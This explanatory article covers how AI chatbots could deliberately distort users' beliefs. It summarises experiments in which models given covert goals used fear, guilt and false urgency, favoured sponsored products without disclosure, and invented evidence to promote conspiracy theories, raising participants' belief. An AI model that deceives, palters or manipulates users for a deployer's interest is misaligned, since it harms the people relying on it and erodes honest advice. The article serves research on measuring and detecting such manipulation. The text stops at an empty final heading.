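# How an AI system could deliberately distort its users' beliefs

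## What would it mean for an AI to distort a user's beliefs on purpose?

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and holds a conversation in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, which a developer has trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. People consult chatbots about their health, money, purchases and politics. Requests for information or practical guidance make up nearly half of all exchanges, according to usage research cited in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The companies that run chatbots have their own interests. OpenAI, for example, has begun to place advertisements in ChatGPT. Whoever controls a chatbot could use it to move people towards beliefs that suit the controller and that the evidence does not support.

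### What counts as distortion

Distorting a belief means moving it further from what a balanced account of the available evidence would support. Suppose a fair reading of the studies would justify a confidence of 40 out of 100 that a certain sleep supplement is safe. One user comes to the chatbot at 50 and leaves at 80, going from 10 points off to 40. Another comes at 80, learns about side effects that the label plays down, and leaves at 45, only 5 points off. The chatbot distorted the first user's belief but not the second's, even though the second user's belief moved more.

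Let *b* be the belief that the balanced account supports, *x₀* the user's belief before the conversation and *x₁* the belief after it. The belief shift is *x₁ − x₀*. The distortion is |*x₁ − b*| − |*x₀ − b*|, which is +30 for the first user and −35 for the second. A researcher can calculate the shift from two ratings, but the distortion is harder to measure because someone must also determine *b*. The available evidence can be misleading, so a person can believe what it supports and still be mistaken. On a disputed policy, *b* may be a wide range rather than a single number. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, adds that any working notion of truth is provisional and likely to carry the researchers' biases.

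The formula also misses cases where the AI keeps a belief from changing. A user who arrives at 80 and hears only reassurance leaves at 80, although a balanced answer would have brought the user down towards 40. Detecting this requires comparing the user with similar people who received the balanced answer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in its definition of deception, which covers outputs that maintain false beliefs as well as outputs that induce them.

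### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and paltering

Distortion describes where a belief ends up, while other terms describe how it got there. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) sets out a framework for these other terms, which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, use. The framework starts with influence in general and sets aside two forms: coercion, which works through threats and other incentives that nobody could resist, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. The rest is persuasion, meaning any attempt to shape a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist.

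Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, but much manipulation doesn't involve deception. For example, a chatbot that uses a tired parent's guilt to sell a sleep aid may not leave the parent with any false belief.

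*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopts this scheme, with stricter definitions, for Google DeepMind's experiments on belief change. Under the 2024 definition, whether an output is manipulative depends on its likely effect on the reader. The 2026 paper defines manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and deception as deliberately causing a false belief. A chatbot that frightens its users by accident could therefore meet the 2024 definition of manipulation but not the 2026 one.

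Honest persuasion can change a belief a great deal without distorting it, because the change depends on the evidence. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The user who fell from 80 to 45 could have checked the side effects, found them exaggerated and stayed at 80. Manipulation removes that check, so the manipulator can choose what the person ends up believing.

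Even so, good arguments can lead to a bad result, as when they persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal and that person has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. El-Sayed and colleagues give this example. Scare tactics, in turn, might drive an overconfident user to the right level of caution. The framework would still count that as a harm to the user's autonomy, but the belief is not distorted. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the line between the two kinds of persuasion is hard to draw in practice. The fitness coach in their example cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

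Concealment can help identify deliberate distortion. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) contrasts open advocacy, which a listener can weigh on its merits, with the covert pursuit of a goal that the listener has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. A chatbot that earns commission on a shop's sales gives users a reason to discount what it tells them if it introduces itself as the shop's sales assistant, but not if it calls itself a "sleep adviser".

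Paltering is deception by means of true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which passively leaves out relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. On the traditional definition, Mary has not lied, because she believes what she said. A chatbot could do the same by saying that a manufacturer's trial found no serious harm, if the trial followed only forty people for two weeks.

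Selective framing, a wider category than paltering, means choosing, ordering or wording information so that it favours one conclusion. Some of it is unavoidable, since every answer has to put something first. It becomes paltering when the speaker uses it to create a false impression.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose a user who sleeps badly asks a health assistant whether a supplement is safe, and the company behind the assistant earns money on every bottle. The supplement is like one that Akbulut and colleagues invented for their study. It brings on sleep quickly and reliably but raises the risk of grogginess the next morning. A balanced answer would mention both effects, ask what else the user takes, and admit how much the studies haven't settled.

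The developer and the deployer both shape the answer a user receives. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds a product on it and sets its instructions. One company may be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| First training | The developer selects the text; its many writers shape it without controlling it | Almost nothing |
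| Post-training | The developer, through its raters, reward model and guidelines | Statements of intended behaviour, where the developer publishes them |
| System prompt | The deployer, within the developer's rules | Usually nothing |
| Retrieved sources | The deployer picks the search tool or database; outside publishers write the pages | Any links the product displays, but not the pages the search passed over |
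| Stored memories | The deployer decides what to keep and use, sometimes with the user's say | In some products, a list that the user can edit |
| Interface | The deployer | The screen, but not the alternatives that the designers rejected |

Initial training teaches a model to predict how a text will continue. As *AI Deception* (2023) points out, this is a different goal from describing the world accurately, and a model that imitates human writing picks up human misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. If sellers wrote most of the web text about a supplement, the model starts out with the sellers' view of it. The developer can also add to what the model has learned through further training. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training on documents that resemble the original text as a more effective way to update what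 a model has learned about the world than training on chat transcripts.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves with users. In a common version, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot to give the kinds of answers raters like. If they prefer a warm, confident "yes, it's safe" to a hedged paragraph about grogginess, the chatbot becomes more likely to give the confident answer. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

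A deployer can give a model standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives along with the user's question. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells Claude to assume that the user may not be able to see these instructions. It also tells Claude to follow restrictions that seem odd if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, and to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. Its example is an airline that forbids its assistant to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not take a remark about storms as a forecast of delays. A supplement seller could likewise forbid talk of drug interactions, and the instruction could be worded identically whether the seller was properly reluctant to give medical advice or wanted to hide the risk.

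Wu and colleagues tested how far 23 models, the newest of them from late 2025, would go along with a deployer's interest. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, giving priority to airlines that paid a commission. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight more than half of the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. The models rarely lied about a flight's features, but some did something closer to selective framing: Grok 4.1 described the sponsored option in disproportionately flattering terms in 96% of trials, and GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89%. The experiment measured the models' answers, not their effect on users' beliefs. In follow-up tests on twelve models, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed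 the pull towards sponsored products, so the models could evidently produce a fair comparison all along. The request did not remove the pull towards harmful sponsored products.

Many chatbots also look things up before they answer. Anthropic instructs Claude to treat instructions in search results and documents as information, not commands. That helps when someone has planted instructions in a web page, but a one-sided set of sources can bias an answer without containing any instructions. For example, an assistant whose database holds only the manufacturer's leaflets about a product can mislead users even if it summarises them faithfully.

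An AI system with stored memories can draw on facts from earlier conversations, such as that a user is anxious and dreads another sleepless night. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, since a good adviser also tailors reasons to the person. But they warn that personalisation makes manipulation more effective, giving the example of fearmongering aimed at someone prone to anxiety.

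The last layer is the interface, which consists of the buttons, defaults, order of options and questions the assistant asks back. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a shopping platform could ask customers only about the quality in which a sponsored product excels, then pass their truthful answers to a recommender that has no information about the sponsorship. Such a platform would ask the user in our sleep example how quickly they want to fall asleep, but never whether they drive to work.

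### Chosen, tolerated or unintended

Suppose the assistant replies that the supplement is safe and doesn't mention the grogginess. The user would see the same reply in each of three cases. Someone may have chosen this slant and written it into the system prompt or trained it into the model. The slant may instead have been unplanned, but the deployer's staff noticed in testing that the model leaves out side effects, saw that sales were good and left the behavior in place. Or the model may have picked up the omission from marketing copy without anyone at either company knowing.

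Shi and colleagues similarly give three possible explanations for a model's false claim that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack accurate information, may have learned in training that agreement is rewarded, or may be pursuing an objective that the user's false belief would serve. These explanations concern what happens in the model, while the distinction between chosen, tolerated and unintended slant concerns people. The two distinctions are independent, so a company can deliberately slant a model that has no goals. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* notes that ordinary definitions of deception require an intent to deceive. With a chatbot, that intent can belong entirely to the people who built or configured it.

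A single answer can't settle which case it is, but controlled comparisons can narrow it down. One is to change who profits and hold everything else fixed. Wu and colleagues drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular brand could not explain the results. If the assistant's reassurance shifts from one supplement to another when the commission does, something in the product is responding to the money. Another is to remove or replace the layers one at a time, by asking the same model the same question without the deployer's instructions, with different sources, or with an empty memory. If the answer mentions the grogginess again once the system prompt is removed, the slant came from the deployer's side.

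Finding where a slant arises still doesn't establish motive, as the airline's weather rule shows. For that, an investigator needs records, such as instructions and their drafts, guidelines for raters, orders for training data, test reports, and messages about what to do with the results. Records of a chosen slant should predate its effect, while records of a tolerated one come after it, typically as a test result followed by a decision to ship anyway. A case can also change category over time. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach a model unwanted behaviour, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. A company that finds the bug and leaves it in place has moved from the third case to the second. A lack of records proves little, though, because a company that never tests for slant will have no reports of any.

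OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. The word "intentionally" limits the first promise to deliberate slant. By contrast, the draft of the EU's AI Act that El-Sayed and colleagues quote covered manipulative techniques "with the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour, so a regulator would not have to prove that distortion was the goal. The technique itself still had to be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and significant harm had to be at least likely. A supplement seller who only left a convenient bias uncorrected might therefore fall outside the draft.

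## How can the effect on beliefs be measured?

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's effect on beliefs with a randomised experiment. Each participant rates a statement, such as "this supplement is safe", from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assign each participant either to talk to the chatbot or to join a comparison group, which might read a leaflet, talk to a neutral chatbot or do nothing. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

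The first rating shows what people believed at the start. Without it, a final average of 70 could mean that the chatbot raised the average from 50, or that it was 70 all along. Without random assignment, people keen to buy a supplement might choose the chatbot group, and their keenness would look like an effect of the chatbot. With enough participants, random assignment spreads keenness, age and prior knowledge about evenly between the groups.

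The comparison group shows how much beliefs would have changed without the chatbot. People may change their ratings because they have spent ten minutes thinking about the question, and those who first gave an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time. Suppose the average rating rises from 50 to 62 in the chatbot group and from 50 to 55 in the comparison group. The chatbot's effect is then 7 points, not 12. The effect might be larger or smaller against a different comparison group, so a result means little unless we know what that group did.

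Shen and colleagues used this kind of design to study hidden incentives. In their study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked OpenAI's GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement before and after five to ten exchanges with the model. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial to the user, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other two, it had neither. In half of the conditions, the model also had the participant's personal profile.

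Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction. That average includes people who moved away from the position the model was promoting and people who placed the slider differently without changing their minds. When direction was counted, the median change was close to zero. The reported shift can therefore seem large or small depending on how researchers calculate it.

### Reading an odds ratio

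Many studies instead count how many people's beliefs cross some threshold, and compare the groups with an odds ratio. Take another invented example, in which 100 people in each group start out opposed to the view they are about to hear. In the control group 30 change sides, and in the AI group 45 do. The odds of changing sides are the number who did divided by the number who did not:

- Control group: 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43
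- AI group: 45 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.82
- Odds ratio: 0.82 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.9

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the groups did equally well, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the AI did worse. Here the odds ratio is 1.9, but 1.5 times as many people changed sides in the AI group as in the control group (45 compared with 30). Reading an odds ratio as "times as many people" exaggerates the difference, and the exaggeration grows as the outcome becomes more common.

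### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the first, "explicit steering", the system prompt gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the second, "non-explicit steering", the prompt gave the model the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it included an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. People in the control condition turned over a set of information cards and did not interact with the AI.

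In the policy experiments, the model argued for or against a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. In the finance experiments, participants divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

The researchers measured belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal "flipped" if they crossed 50. Someone who started at 50 or on the model's side had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. If the model is pushing toward 100, a move from 60 to 85 counts, but one from 60 to 75 does not. These cut-offs make results easy to count but discard information about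 how far people moved. For example, a person who goes from 49 to 51 has flipped, while one who goes from 10 to 45 has not.

Participants could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus payment, ask to see a financial adviser or stake bonus money on their chosen investments, and consult a health adviser or trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

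The table lists the odds ratios relative to the cards, first for explicit steering and then for non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Flipped belief | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
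| Petition or request for advice | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Giving up or staking money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The AI had its largest effect in finance. With explicit steering, 49% of the participants who could strengthen their belief did so, against 17% of those who read cards. The effect was smaller in public policy, where the figures were 56% and 47%. Behaviour changed less than belief. With explicit steering, about 40% of people signed a petition favouring the model's side, against 34% with the cards, and 62% staked bonus money on their investments, against 52%. In health, the study found no clear effect on behaviour.

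The AI with only a covert goal strengthened beliefs about health less often than the cards did. Half of its participants' beliefs strengthened enough to count, compared with 58% for those who read cards. This may be partly due to the model. People in the health experiments rated it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than people in the other domains did, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the text in its instructions.

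The cards probably mattered too. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users, and they strengthened far more people's beliefs than the finance cards, which summarised analysts' opinions. The explicitly steered AI strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but its odds ratio was lower in health because the cards it was compared with were much more effective there. The AI was therefore least effective in health only relative to these cards, and different cards might have changed the order of the domains.

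Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to act on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons pool the conditions, so they show that the populations responded differently to the tasks, but not that AI is more persuasive in one country than in another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, adds that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The company has released the materials other researchers would need to run the same kind of study.

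### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, meaning how often the model used manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, meaning how much people's beliefs or actions changed. They had a language model search the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
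- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform

Under explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when the model had only a covert goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

One reason may be that some cues backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations are exploratory, and cause could run the other way. A model might appeal to guilt because the participant is already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the appeal and its failure to persuade.

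The cue count also misses much of what could persuade someone. None of the eight cues covers selective framing, so a response that relies entirely on it would count as free of manipulation. The model with a covert goal was still arguing for one view, and its arguments could change minds even if they didn't appeal to fear or guilt.

Scoring also adds some error. The language model used to find cues was right about 95% of clear examples, as judged by experts, but matched human raters on only 57% of a set weighted towards difficult cases. Because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, they could not test whether cues explain why explicit steering did work better in some cases, such as flipping beliefs about health.

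Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier study of 610 people in the UK with a similar result. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two did not differ significantly in how well they changed beliefs or behaviour. The company relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model is close to a dangerous level of manipulative ability. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the company's alert threshold. In the nine-experiment study, however, Gemini 3 Pro reached 4.76. A threshold for an odds ratio is hard to interpret unless the task, the participants and the comparison material stay the same.

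### What a comparison with one-sided cards can show

The control group in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments read one-sided material. The researchers chose at random which option to promote to each participant. In the health experiments, a control participant assigned to the fast-acting sleep supplement read three favourable reviews of it and three unfavourable reviews of the alternative. The odds ratios therefore show how much more often a one-sided conversation changed people's minds than one-sided reading did.

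The odds ratios do not measure how far either group ended up from the view that the evidence supports. If the cards and the chatbot both pushed everyone 20 points in the wrong direction, the odds ratio would be 1, so the health result is not evidence that the chatbot was harmless. The large ratios in finance do not prove distortion either, because a conversation can also help people understand an investment, as Akbulut and colleagues point out.

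However, random directions make it possible to infer some distortion without knowing the balanced belief *b*. A person whose belief strengthened upwards began at 50 or above and moved at least half the distance to 100. This brings the person closer to *b* only if *b* is above 62.5, the midpoint of the lowest such move, from 50 to 75. Strengthening downwards is likewise an improvement only if *b* is below 37.5. A question with a single balanced answer cannot meet both conditions, so an AI that strengthens beliefs in both directions on that question must be distorting some of them. The published odds ratios combine the two directions, so they can't be used to work out how often this happened. The argument is weaker for the supplements, because the better choice depends on how much a person minds a groggy morning.

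### Benchmarks, simulated users and paired prompts

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically expose participants to serious harm. Many studies therefore test only what a model writes. In a benchmark, researchers give different models the same scenarios and score their responses. *CogManip* (2026), for example, covers 15 manipulation strategies and 1,000 scenarios, and compares 13 models across 13,000 conversations.

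Benchmarks can track changes between models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts how often models try to persuade a user when asked to. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, almost never did. But scores can depend heavily on the test. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates of manipulation varied widely with the scenario and the structure of the prompt, and that the most extreme rates appeared only when the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation.

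Even a reliable benchmark would measure a system's propensity to manipulate, which may only weakly predict changes in a user's beliefs. Shen and colleagues tested this by applying the scoring prompts from four earlier projects to their 1,035 conversations. They correlated each score with the size of the participant's belief shift, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Almost all the correlations were close to zero. The highest, 0.14, was for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was rather than for a manipulation detector.

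Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, much better than the detectors' results. A straight-line relationship would account for about 14% to 21% of the variation in belief shifts (the square of the correlation). The typical error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 20 to 22 points. Since the shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, predicting the average shift for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

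Adding each participant's age, personality and values barely improved the predictions. The best result, a correlation of 0.54, came from conversations in which GPT-4o had a harmful incentive and a profile of the participant. Shen and colleagues suspect that shifts are easier to predict when the persuasion is more obvious. If so, the method would work least well on the subtle steering that an auditor most needs to find. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may predict better. For now, such predictions could help choose which conversations to examine, but they can't replace people's own ratings.

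Another shortcut is to have a second language model play the user. Researchers can then run thousands of conversations without putting anyone at risk, but the conversations may not resemble real ones. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy tests, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of responses to simulated users under explicit steering, more than twice the rate with real people. With only a covert goal, the rate was 22.3% with simulated users and 8.8% with real people. A control version that simply helped the simulated user decide produced cues in 1.9% of responses. The researchers think the higher rates probably reflect differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

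Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared real people with simulations of them. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each person, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and actual starting view. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Without the real starting views, all six failed. An experimenter who invents both the users and their initial beliefs therefore has little reason to trust the resulting changes in belief.

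Simulated users may also be too easily satisfied. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks that required an AI agent's help, and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes another problem, which would remain even if the simulated opinions looked realistic: changing what a simulated user reads may also change other characteristics the model gives that user. If an aggressive sales pitch leads the model to simulate a more gullible customer, the group that reads the pitch differs from the comparison group in more than the pitch, and the experiment loses the benefit of random assignment.

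A paired-prompt test doesn't require a user. The tester asks a model the same question twice, changing one detail that should not matter, and compares the answers. For example, the tester might ask about the safety of two supplements with identical ingredients and trial results but different makers, one of which pays the deployer. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, the tester has to repeat both versions many times. If warnings about grogginess appear regularly for one maker and rarely for the other, the maker's name is affecting the answer.

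Such a test can reveal a slant without anyone deciding what the ideal answer is, but only if the detail really is irrelevant. Medical advice, for example, may rightly depend on a user's age. The test also misses any slant that affects both answers equally, such as a habit of playing down the side effects of every supplement. A difference between two answers does not show which is misleading, or whether either would change a reader's mind.

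### From belief shift to distortion

None of these measures can prove distortion on its own, because none establishes the balanced belief *b*. In Shen and colleagues' study, the odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive, which is good evidence of steering. But several of the study's statements, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", have no agreed correct rating. Showing distortion would also require establishing what a fair answer would have led those people to believe.

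The simplest solution is to test statements already known to be true or false, so that *b* lies near 0 or 100 and any move away from *b* counts as distortion. For less settled questions, researchers can add a group that receives a balanced answer and measure how far the beliefs of the chatbot's users end up from that group's. This comparison also detects a chatbot that merely keeps a mistaken belief in place.

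This works only if the balanced answer is actually balanced. Reviewers with different views, or no stake in the result, could agree on its contents before the experiment starts. They also need to compare the chatbot's answers with a list of what a fair answer would include, because a search for false statements would miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

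## Can an AI told to argue for a falsehood make people believe it?

The simplest way to slant a chatbot is to tell it what to argue for. A deployer can do this with a few lines in the system prompt, without training a model or collecting data on users. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well this works, in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot.

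Conspiracy theories make a good test because the balanced belief *b* is usually close to 0. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' chosen theories false and 2% true. So, with few exceptions, a conversation that raised someone's belief also distorted it.

### How the conversations worked

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, such as that the Moon landings were a hoax, and wrote why they partly believed and partly doubted it. A language model restated the theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In every study except the third, the instructions also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

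Participants sent four or five messages on average, and a typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes, depending on the study. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that what they read might not be accurate. After the conversation, they rated the same sentence again.

One participant suspected that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their belief in this at 49. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been told to argue for the theory, agreed and supplied invented evidence. The participant's rating rose to 99.

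### How far beliefs moved

Few people moved that far. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, for the models that usually followed their instructions. The last column shows the share of checkable claims that an automated fact-checker rated false when the model was told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when told to argue for it |
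|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Study 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Study 3: standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Study 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Average belief in the theory started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Chance could explain the difference in size between the two effects. Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o, and the results were nearly the same. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, so its safeguards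 rarely stopped it.

None of the studies included a group that had no conversation. Costello and colleagues left one out because people in earlier experiments of this kind hardly changed their beliefs after talking to an AI about something unrelated. Even if rating a theory twice did shift people's ratings here, it would affect both groups alike, so it couldn't explain the 25.7-point gap that opened between them in Study 1. It would only change how much of the gap came from raising belief and how much from lowering it. If everyone's rating would have drifted up by 3 points anyway, the chatbot raised belief by 10.6 points in one group and lowered it by 15.1 in the other.

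The averages also don't show how the size of the changes differed between the two groups. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Small changes were more common among those who heard the case for their theory. The misleading chatbot more often persuaded people that a theory might be true than convinced them that it was.

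All of these people were undecided at the start, so the chatbot had room to move them in either direction. The experiments didn't test whether the same instruction would work on someone who is sure that a theory is false. But people often ask a chatbot for advice because they haven't made up their minds, like the user wondering whether a sleep supplement is safe. The participants may be a reasonable match for these users.

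### Telling the model to be accurate

Study 3 used the standard GPT-4o again, with 818 new participants. This time the researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. The chatbot arguing against the theory was about as effective as before.

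Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't do as it was told. In 14.8% of cases it made no attempt to promote the theory. It often began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as in Study 2. Some effect remained partly because a selection of true statements can also mislead.

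Study 3 is weaker evidence than a single randomised experiment would be. Its participants were recruited separately from those in Study 2 and were about eleven years younger on average, and the researchers didn't register the comparison in advance. But if the new participants had been harder to persuade, the case against the theory should also have become less persuasive, and it did so only slightly. The researchers changed two things at once, demanding accuracy and no longer inviting the model to make things up, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

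A deployer who wants to mislead people would have no reason to add such an instruction. To protect users from that deployer, the developer would have to build the restraint into the model, so that it holds even when the deployer instructs the model to mislead in the system prompt.

### Four models, one of which mostly refused

Study 4 tested whether developers had done this. The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. All four had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

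GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in most of the rest. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Among the people who were supposed to hear the case for their theory, belief in it fell by 14.0 points on average.

The other three models obeyed in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. These increases are larger than GPT-4o's, but the models also wrote about twice as much text per conversation as the standard GPT-4o, and the participants were different. Within Study 4, where random assignment makes the comparison fairer, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern between false claims and persuasion.

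A model's caution about obviously dangerous requests may well not extend to ordinary falsehoods. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories 97% of the time, whereas the previous version, Claude Opus 4.5, almost never tried to persuade users on plainly harmful subjects in FAR.AI's benchmark. Some of that gap could be due to differences between the two versions.

### People liked the misleading chatbot better

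In Study 1, people rated the strength of the arguments for their theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and the arguments against it at 3.84. They also said that the misleading chatbot gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and was more collaborative. They considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Study 2 produced the same pattern of ratings.

Trust in AI in general rose after both kinds of conversation. In Study 1 it rose more after the misleading one, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. In Study 2 it also rose more after the misleading one, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

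Costello and colleagues suggest that this happened because people had picked theories they already half believed, so the chatbot confirmed their judgement when it argued for the theory and had to challenge it when it argued against. A company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction could not tell from these ratings that it was misleading people, and might even conclude that the misleading version was the better product.

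Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in both directions, while frequent users of AI shifted theirs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

### What correction undid

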